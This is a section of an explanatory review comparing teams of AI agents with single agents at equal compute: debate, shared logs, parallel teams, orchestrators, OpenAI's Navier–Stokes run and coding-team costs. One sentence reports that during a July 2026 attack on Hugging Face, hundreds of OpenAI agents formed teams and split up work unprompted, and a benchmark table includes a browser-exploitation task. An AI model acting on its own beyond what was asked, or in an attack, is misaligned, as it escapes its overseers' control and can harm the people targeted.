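The board question is easy to split because each worker can find one company's directors without knowing another's, and returns a short list that the lead agent can use directly. Anthropic recommends teams of agents for valuable tasks with many parallel parts, more information than fits into one context window, or many complicated tools. It advises against them when all the agents need the same context or when the parts depend heavily on each other.

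The Minecraft problems are of the second type, because every action changes a shared inventory. In one problem, a single agent turned its only log into charcoal when it needed the log for planks. A team can make the same mistake if one worker uses up a material without knowing that another worker needs it.

In June 2025, Anthropic said that most programming is hard to divide. Cursor's later results suggest that the difficulty depends on how much is already decided. SQLite's manual had specified how the finished program should behave, and the compiler revealed many of the mismatches between parts. Translating an existing program has similar advantages. The Decoder reports that 64 instances of a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 wrote most of a new Rust version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days for about $165,000. When the goal is described more vaguely, planners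 have to make more decisions themselves and pass each one on to every worker it affects.

It may also be better to start with one agent and divide the task only when the need becomes clear. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a plain team with subagents did worse than a simple single agent for both models on both benchmarks. Their own system begins with one agent, which can split off parts after it has seen what the work involves. It chose to split 39 tasks and solved 22 of them. When Shen and colleagues reran those 39 tasks with splitting disabled, it solved 13.

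## Agents that work as peers and share what they find

A worker in an orchestrator-worker team learns about the others' results only if the orchestrator passes them on. In a flat team, the agents read each other's findings directly and decide what to use. This helps most when they can tell better results from worse ones. Telling them apart was the main difficulty with the earliest version of this approach.

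### Debate between models

Du and colleagues proposed debate between language models in 2023. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and write new ones, repeating this for a few rounds. Du and colleagues reported better reasoning and fewer factual errors. But in 2024, Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat methods that need less computation, including a plain majority vote over separate answers. This fits Choi and colleagues' later finding, described in the first section, that a vote on the opening answers beat the debate that followed.

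Some simple arithmetic shows why another round may not help. Let $p$ be the proportion of agents that are right before the round. If a fraction $a$ of the wrong agents switch to the right answer and a fraction $b$ of the right agents switch to a wrong one, the new proportion is

$$p' = p + a(1-p) - bp.$$

Suppose that in each round 20% of the wrong agents correct themselves and 10% of the right ones switch to a wrong answer. A group that starts with 50% of its agents right rises to 55% after one round, but a group that starts at 70% falls to 69% because it has more right answers to lose. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both groups to about 67%. In practice the rates change, partly because agents tend to give in to a majority even when it is wrong.

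Part of any gain may also be unrelated to the other agents. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic test, agents improved just as much when they reread only their own answers.

The exchange is much more useful when agents can test an answer before adopting it. An agent with the right answer then has little reason to switch, so $b$ is close to zero and a round can do little harm.

### Sharing results that agents can check

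In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, where finishing a level proves that an idea worked. Their agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no assigned roles. Each agent had its own context but wrote its findings, failures and evidence to a shared log. At the start, each had to claim an approach that no teammate had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep some variation of its own.

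Teams of three solved 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Park and colleagues calculate that matching a team of five would take 33 independent agents.

Two of the 25 games account for nearly 90% of the gain with five agents. On one, every team succeeded, while the best of five independent agents would have succeeded 40% of the time. On the other, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams succeeded in 13 of 20. Luck is unlikely to explain the second result, because even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible rate after 64 failures, the best of five would succeed only 21% of the time. The limit on each agent's actions is a more likely explanation. An agent working alone has to discover all the rules within its own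 limit, while a team member can also use what the other four discover.

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. Independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 tokens, because a team puts some effort into coordination before it has much to share. But matching the teams' final scores with independent agents would have taken larger groups and about four to five times as many tokens as the teams used.

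The advantage also depended on whether agents could measure their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents often can't tell which of two unfinished solutions is better. A team of two beat one agent there, but not the better of two independent agents. By contrast, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that could measure their progress spent 96 hours compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits. At the required accuracy of 99.4%, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the smallest human-written version.

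### One hundred agents in teams of ten

Wang and colleagues combined teamwork with repeated attempts in a method called parallel agent teams, which runs several small flat teams without contact between them and keeps the best team's result. They tested it on the same 12 tasks and with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, as in their best-of-N measurements.

Each agent's prompt included a request to post clear successes and failures on its team's forum, with the exact change and the score, but using the forum was voluntary. A team's score was its best member's result, so a fair comparison for a team of ten is the best result from ten separate agents.

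| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity measurements in geophysics | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Tracing groundwater pollution to its source | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
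| Balancing load between processors | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| GPU code for one layer of a model | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| GPU code for producing one token | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| GPU code for an image model | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Structural design | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

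With 100 agents, the teams beat independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, by 27% on average. The average gain falls to 12% without the formal proof task, where the best team closed nearly three times as many gaps as the best of 100 separate agents.

The first two columns show the effect of communication without repeated team attempts. One team of ten did better than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. The average gain across all 12 was 10%, or 3% without the proof. Sharing notes within a single team therefore added little on a typical task, but the advantage became substantial when several teams worked in parallel.

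Wang and colleagues give different reasons for a single team's losses on four tasks. The pollution and load-balancing teams' results varied a lot from run to run, so one team could easily do badly. In advertising, ten separate agents already came close to the best score any method reached. On the token-producing GPU task, almost every attempt scored zero, which left the agents with little to share.

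The last column is less certain than the others, because there were only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and the best of ten teams is close to the best single run. Even with equal numbers of agents, some of the gain could come from extra work rather than from what the agents shared, because a team member used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent, depending on the task.

A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teamwork. Teams did better than independent agents on three of eight tasks and about equally well on three. Independent agents had a small lead on the formal proof, and they led on the browser task until both methods reached the maximum score. A few independent attempts are enough when a model can nearly solve a task alone.

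Teams of agents running a cheap model can still be an alternative to a better model. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, Qwen teams outscored those agents on four of eight tasks. On the formal proof, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the five GPT-5.6-sol agents.

### Why several small teams can beat one large team

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also put up to 100 agents in a single team. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. In geophysics, one of the two, it scored 27.5, compared with 33.1 for the best separate agent and 34.6 for the small teams.

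The explanation uses the best-of-N formula from the section on independent attempts, with a team in place of an agent. If $B$ agents form teams of size $k$, the expected best score is

$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k\,a_{B/k}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of one team's score. The number $a_N$ is how many standard deviations the best of $N$ draws adds to the mean. It is 2.51 for 100 draws, 1.54 for ten and zero for one.

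On the network task, the formula predicted a best score of 81.7 for 100 separate agents, as the earlier section showed. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the predicted best score for ten teams was $79.0 + 1.54 \times 8.5 = 92.1$. The actual best scores were 81.5 for the separate agents and 95.1 for the teams. Forming teams cut the number of draws from 100 to 10, but the rise in the average score from 52.1 to 79.0 more than offset that loss.

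A single team of 100 gets only one draw, so its expected score is its mean, $\mu_{100}$. Adding members helps only if it raises that mean, which fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 members.

The disadvantage of having fewer draws also shrinks as the budget grows. If the results of teams and single agents vary equally, a team of ten must average 1.30 standard deviations more than a single agent to be worthwhile with a budget of 20 agents, but only 0.97 with 100 and 0.73 with 1,000. A developer who runs a small trial could therefore reject teams that would be worthwhile on a larger scale.

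The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. On the other three, it wrongly predicted a win for the separate agents because failed runs inflated the standard deviation, as in the advertising task.

The best team size is much less certain than the advantage of using several teams. On the network task, two teams of 50 both scored a perfect 100, while 20 teams of five did slightly worse than 100 separate agents. Wang and colleagues ran the largest teams only once or twice per task, and the forum worked differently for those teams, listing only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. A better forum might let a team of 100 do better. But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where most of the gain from multiple agents came from going from one to ten.

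### What the agents shared, and what a manager changed

Wang and colleagues analysed 166,831 forum posts from 707 Qwen runs. The agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, with short labels such as WIN and FAIL. Replies typically came within 13 minutes of the earlier post. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, but they didn't simply defer to whichever agent was ahead.

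The agents developed some habits that the prompt hadn't asked for. In the pollution task, an agent had to guess the location, size and timing of a hidden source, and could submit a guess only every two minutes. In 86% of the teams on this task, agents began to announce which guess they would try next so that nobody else would use up a submission on it. But in two runs that the researchers could check in detail, about a third of the announcements were for guesses that a teammate had already tried.

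Agents also copied good results quickly. In one team of nine, after one agent found a new best guess, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying raises a team's average because a weak member doesn't have to find the good solution alone. It also reduces the variety of approaches, and Wang and colleagues think this is why very large teams stop improving. Teams with separate forums can't copy each other, so each can settle on a different solution.

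To test whether a manager would help, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned work to nine workers and collected their reports. The workers couldn't contact each other. On all three tasks reported, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the flat teams' average of 76.5. Workers had to wait for new assignments, and they learned of each other's discoveries only if the orchestrator passed them on.

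This result applies to one kind of manager and one kind of task. Anthropic's question about company boards had parts that workers could finish separately, whereas the agents here were all trying to improve a single solution. In that situation, learning that a teammate has found something better may help an agent more than a clear assignment.

Agents rarely took charge on their own. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of the 707 runs. In one of these, an agent organised its four teammates for five hours and told one of them to stop submitting guesses, which left that teammate mostly waiting for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of the same size.

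### Training agents to work together at OpenAI

The Qwen agents learned about the forum from their prompt, whereas OpenAI has trained models to cooperate. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in interviews in 2026 that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of its Kimi team and left the workers unchanged.

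Brown said that earlier reasoning models worked badly with peers because OpenAI had trained them to think alone. A message from another agent interrupted their reasoning, and they tended to keep working alone. His explanation is plausible, because a model that never receives a useful message during training can't learn when one is worth reading.

He said multi-agent behaviour was very difficult to train, but mainly credited the recent improvement to models becoming more general and more powerful. His account therefore doesn't show how much joint training adds. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the same model in the same kind of team, one trained with other agents and one trained alone.

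Understanding AI also reports that during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted.

In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown describes a team of agents as a way to use more computation on a problem without waiting years for one agent to finish. He considers a team less efficient than a single agent because no member has the whole context. He also says there isn't yet good science on teams of thousands.

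### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's largest publicly known team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows.

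The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes effort. If all of these came from the 10,000 agents, each agent sent about one message every 20 minutes and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, so by far most of the work was each agent's own reasoning.

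The proof still seems likely to be right, but this is not fully settled. OpenAI published it as a paper and in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* still counted only one of the seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved before that month's new claims.

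One of those claims also concerns Navier–Stokes and is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper, written with the help of AI, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

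The run is poor evidence of what 10,000 agents add, even if OpenAI's proof is right, because too many other things changed. The model was new and, in OpenAI's words, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. People decided which forms of the problem each group of agents should attempt and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and gave those ideas to other groups, including the one that succeeded.

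The agents also had a solution to a related problem. Nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and had found that such a fluid can also reach infinite speed. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. A group a hundredth of the size had therefore already produced a major result with this model, though on a problem that OpenAI considered easier.

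Brown mainly credits the strength of the model. "I wouldn’t even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as quoted by Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller run because running thousands of agents is expensive. Its executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

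Brown's 10% is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and it is unclear what the percentage refers to. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of running time. A single agent might have needed much less, since it wouldn't have repeated other agents' work, but it would hardly have finished within the week. The team of agents therefore deserves a lot of credit for the proof being ready on 5 September, though it may deserve little for the model being able to find the proof at all. Understanding AI similarly suggests that the agents mainly saved time.

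The puzzle game that only teams solved suggests that sharing can sometimes do more than save time, but nobody has shown this for Navier–Stokes. Runs with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all with the same model version and the same starting Euler result, would show how much team size mattered. Another run with 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange messages would show how much of the benefit came from communication.

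## Teams against single agents on the same compute budget

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run and Anthropic's 90.2% gain can't show how much teamwork contributed, because other things changed too. Compute-matched experiments isolate the effect of teamwork better because they give a single agent and a team the same budget. With small budgets, the single agent usually does at least as well as the team. Teams have done better in some longer experiments where the agents could measure their progress.

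### Five designs on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison, by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, covers 260 configurations. They tested nine models on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more. Each model worked as a single agent and in four multi-agent designs: an independent group, an orchestrator with workers, a flat team, and a hybrid in which workers had an orchestrator but could also contact each other. Every design had the same tools and prompts and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives average scores in percent for three of the designs. The whole numbers are calculated from the published percentage changes.

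| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent group | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

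Flat teams slightly outperformed single agents in web research (34.7) and office tasks (66.4). On SWE-bench Verified, all four multi-agent designs did worse than a single agent. Across all six benchmarks, single agents averaged 46.6% and flat teams 47.7%, because large gains on some benchmarks were nearly offset by large losses on others.

In PlanCraft, dividing a task among agents can hurt performance. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. When an orchestrator split the same job among three agents, one researched the recipe, which takes one instant lookup, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

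A financial question often has parts that don't depend on each other. In one example, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do its searches one after another and covered less.

The study's largest relative gain was 80.8% (28 points), for orchestrated teams in finance, and its largest relative loss was 70.0% (40 points), for independent groups in planning. The loss is weak evidence about best-of-N sampling, because the independent groups had no vote or verifier, and the software just joined the agents' answers together.

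The equal budget also leaves out some of the tokens used. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and an orchestrated team 27.7, so 4,800 tokens allow about 670 tokens of reasoning per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. Kim and colleagues also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated teams. Since both succeeded about equally often, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens of some kind. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the teams' gain in finance, and their losses elsewhere are more striking because they came despite the extra tokens.

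### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results to predict when more agents help. In this model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is positive when $P$ is low and reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which the study converts to a score of about 45%. The idea is reasonable, because an agent that already does well has less to gain from help, while coordination still costs something.

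The threshold is highly uncertain. The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a point above the average can't be exactly 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 is also no longer clearly different from zero once the calculation allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score still predicts performance after that correction, but this only means that all designs tend to do better on tasks that suit a single agent.

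Kim and colleagues checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four multi-agent designs would beat a single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, so the uncertainty is about 20 points in either direction, and the 16 cases were also in the data used to build the statistical model. Chance can also produce a similar pattern, because when a single agent happens to score high on 20 tasks, the team's gain over it looks small even if the team is no worse than usual.

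The full statistical model explains only part of the differences in scores between configurations. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect predictions and 0 would mean predictions no better than the average score. An earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, reported 0.513. A much simpler model that includes only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of configurations left out of the data used to fit it, but that data included other results from the same benchmarks. Its predictions of actual scores were less reliable on a benchmark left out entirely. The language models tested are from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

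Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their teams, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They limited the tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent scored low enough for the rule to predict that a team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

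This is evidence against applying the rule to conversations, but it doesn't fairly test every possible team. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment, but didn't run the full repeat.

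### The 17.2-fold error figure

The study by Kim and colleagues is also the source of the often-quoted claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This can't mean 17.2 times as many failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a group that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. Independent groups failed 63.0%, 1.18 times as many, and orchestrated teams failed 53.7%, about the same as single agents. Kim and colleagues put the task-level error factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

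The factor of 17.2 for independent groups comes from the agents' traces, the records of what they wrote and did. Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in these traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 5.1 for hybrids and 7.8 for flat teams. The highest value is strange for independent groups, since their members never coordinate and the study's separate count of error types lists no coordination failures for them. The trace measure also had no clear effect of its own on success in the statistical model. It may reflect wasted work, but it is a poor guide to how often a group of agents will get a task wrong.

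### One agent with all the reasoning tokens

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela of Stanford University published a stricter comparison on questions that require several connected facts, such as where the founder of a certain film's production company was born. They gave a single agent and a whole team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The agents in a team had to share this allowance.

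They tested five team designs. In the first, a planner split the question into steps and workers passed their results down a chain. In the second, workers answered separate sub-questions at the same time. In the third, agents took roles such as fact extractor and sceptic. In the fourth, two agents debated, and in the fifth, agents answered separately and a judge chose among their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

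| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Sub-questions | Roles | Debate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token results because neither the single agent nor the teams could do any useful reasoning with so few tokens. With every larger allowance, the single agent was either the best system or too close to the best to distinguish. A single Gemini agent did this with fewer tokens than the teams used. With an allowance of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question alone and 530 in the chain.

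Tran and Kiela attribute the teams' lower scores to information lost in messages. Their results support this for the chain, which was still almost four points behind at 10,000 tokens. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered correctly, the chain mentioned the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final response.

Lost information is a less convincing explanation for the group with a judge. Each member read the whole question, and the group went from 8.5 points behind at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 behind at 10,000. Its members probably had too few tokens each at the smaller budget. The study shows that splitting a small token budget is wasteful, but provides weaker evidence about teams whose members all have enough tokens.

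The chain did beat the single agent when the input was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela gave Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens and replaced 30%, 50% or 70% of the words in its input with random ones. The single agent did better at 30%, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. Replacing 70% of the words with a mask symbol had a similar effect. Both systems received the same damaged text, so the chain must have made better use of what was left.

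This test covers only one model and one set of questions, and few real documents consist mostly of random words. Irrelevant sentences on the right topic are closer to what clutters an agent's history. When Tran and Kiela added such sentences, the single agent still outperformed the team.

### Longer searches with a measurable result

The strongest evidence for teams comes from experiments that Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley published on 17 September 2026. But in the puzzle game that only teams solved, each team member could take as many actions as an agent working alone, so a team of five could take five times as many in total.

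Park and colleagues therefore gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions on that game. Its success rate peaked at 10%, while teams with the same total number of actions solved the whole game 65% of the time. On a second game, teams solved 15% of trials, the best of five independent agents about 8%, and the single agent with extra actions none. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of actions, they did worse than a single agent, getting no further than the first level of one game and the third level of the other. Whether a team outperforms a single agent can therefore depend on the size of the budget, even on the same task.

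A second task was to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three agents and sixty single agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each worked for three hours, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best team's program filled 94.5% of its rectangle on average, the best single agent's filled 88.3%, and the best earlier result was 89.4%.

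The winning team won by building on an idea that had seemed to fail. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many other pieces as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and found a way to try every orientation of a piece within the two-second time limit. A third counted contact with the walls too. The best single agent had also tried the contact idea, but didn't develop it as far in three hours.

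These scores compare only the best run on each side, so they don't show how well a team usually performs. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether the results apply beyond a few examples.

Another experiment had the opposite result, although its agents could also measure their progress. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), agents wrote programs to play video games. Each group of four had at most 32 submissions and a million output tokens. Four agents that reviewed each other's work made 59.8% of the possible progress on average, compared with 65.2% for the best of four independent agents and 47.8% for a single run. The team may have run out of budget before sharing could help. It had about 250,000 tokens per agent, and in Park and colleagues' puzzle games, teams overtook independent agents only after about 400,000 each. The two experiments used different models and games,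 however, so this doesn't establish a general threshold.

A team's advantage over a single agent at equal spending can vary even within one study. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team with a single agent running Claude Opus 5.5 at making code faster. After each spent $300 on code for an AMD chip, the team's version was 2.13 times as fast as the original and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. A second task started from code that a team had already made about three times as fast. At $200, the team had improved it by a further 5.6% and the single agent by 4.7%. The gap may have been smaller because little room for improvement was left.

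### Coding teams and what they cost

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams beat single agents on ProgramBench, which tests whether agents can rebuild an existing program. But the teams cost three to seven times as much, and the study deliberately didn't match budgets. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent made only 19 to 22 tool calls per task, while teams made 44 to 140. The single agent might therefore have closed part of the gap by testing the original program for longer before stopping.

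The teams also usually took longer. When the lead agent waited for each worker to finish, a task took about 3.5 times as long as with a single agent. When the lead kept working, the task took only 1.4 times as long, but the team scored about six points lower because the lead often used partial results or finished before its workers did. Detailed instructions to collect every report closed the gap in scores but raised the time to 3.1 times the single agent's.

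To find out where workers were most useful, Samway and colleagues calculated the gain in score for each extra dollar:

$$\eta=\frac{R_{\text{team}}-R_{\text{single}}}{C_{\text{team}}-C_{\text{single}}},$$

where $R$ is the score and $C$ the cost. Using workers only for planning gained 3.8 points per extra $100. Using them for planning, writing and testing gained 1.4, because it cost twice as much in total and scored no higher. In planning, the workers could test different features of the original program at the same time and report what they found. Additional workers for writing code stopped helping beyond four, as they split the code into more files for the lead to put together.

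Cheap models were good enough for planning. A team with a Sol lead and planners using the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more.

The advantage of planning depends on the task. Another test, Commit0, supplies the file layout and function outlines, so much of the plan already exists, and workers helped most there by writing code.

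Adding agents has produced large gains in some studies that didn't hold the compute budget equal. In *Agensh* (2026), the share of tests that a rebuilt program passed rose from 19.3% with one GPT-5.6 Sol agent to 28.8% with 128, under the same six-hour limit. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that a small model's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. These results are useful to someone who can run more agents, but they don't show that a team uses compute better than a single agent would.

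### When separate improvements add up

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which agents that each improve one part will also improve the whole. In the main example, each agent plans routes for three robots on a floor shared with other agents' robots. A route that is good for one agent can still cause a collision with another agent's robot.

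In each round, the agents start from a shared plan and search separately for better routes, using information about collisions an exact verifier found. The verifier then scores each proposal. A coordinator sorts the agents into $\kappa$ groups so that changes within a group can't affect each other, and accepts the improvements from the group with the largest total gain.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the current plan's score and the best possible one. Suppose that the improvements available to individual agents add up to at least $\mu\Delta$, and that each agent finds a fraction $q$ of its own. The agents then find at least $q\mu\Delta$ in total, and the best group accounts for at least $1/\kappa$ of that. If the agents' information about each other's parts is accurate, the remaining difference after a round is therefore, on average,

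$$\Delta_{\text{next}}\le\left(1-\frac{q\mu}{\kappa}\right)\Delta.$$

In the routing experiments, $q$ averaged about two thirds and $\mu$ was at least 0.43. For three agents that can all interfere with each other, $\kappa$ is 3, so with these values the difference shrinks by about 10% or more per round. Inaccurate information about the other parts can stop progress before the team reaches the best plan.

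Progress can also stop if $\mu$ is zero, which means that no agent can improve the plan alone even though a better plan exists. This happens in software when two modules share an interface and changing only one of them would break it.

Teams of three agents running GPT-OSS-120B found collision-free routes in every run, and their routes were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. When the same teams had no information about collisions between different agents' robots, they rarely avoided those collisions. On a larger problem, six agents finished about twice as fast as a single agent in the median run. These experiments support the claim that dividing a large task can make it manageable, but they don't show that teams do better with the same amount of computation, because Ilin and Richtárik expect a team to use more in total.

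### The conditions that favour a team

Task structure explains many of the differences. Teams did well when agents could research separate parts of a financial question or test separate features of a program, and when one agent could build on another's packing method. They did badly when one agent could finish the task in a few steps or when all the actions were part of a single conversation. Household tasks in a simulated environment seem to fall in between. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic practically tied with a single agent, even when the team used two to three times as much computation.

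Task length matters because teams use tokens on coordination early in a task. Kim and colleagues' attempts averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000. Park and colleagues' teams of five used about 24 million output tokens on the puzzle games. The teams' losses with a few thousand tokens are therefore consistent with their wins with millions, though the tasks differed too much to show at what point teams start to outperform single agents.

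The evidence that weaker models gain more from teamwork is less consistent. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* says they do, but the study's scores don't show this clearly. On the harder set of questions, with 10,000 tokens, debate raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, from 42.8% to 45.8%, but lowered the score of the much weaker Qwen3-30B from 27.1% to 24.4%. Teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 puzzle games, so teamwork didn't make up for a model that was too weak. A better guess is that teams help most when one agent can make some progress but rarely finishes, which depends on both the model and the task.

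Most of the teams' clear wins, including those of the parallel teams of ten in the previous section, also involved a verifier, which helps a team decide which findings to keep. A verifier makes independent attempts more useful too, so the more demanding test is whether a team beats the best of several independent agents on the same budget. In the video-game experiment, the team did not beat the best independent agent.

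## How errors accumulate over long tasks, and what contains them

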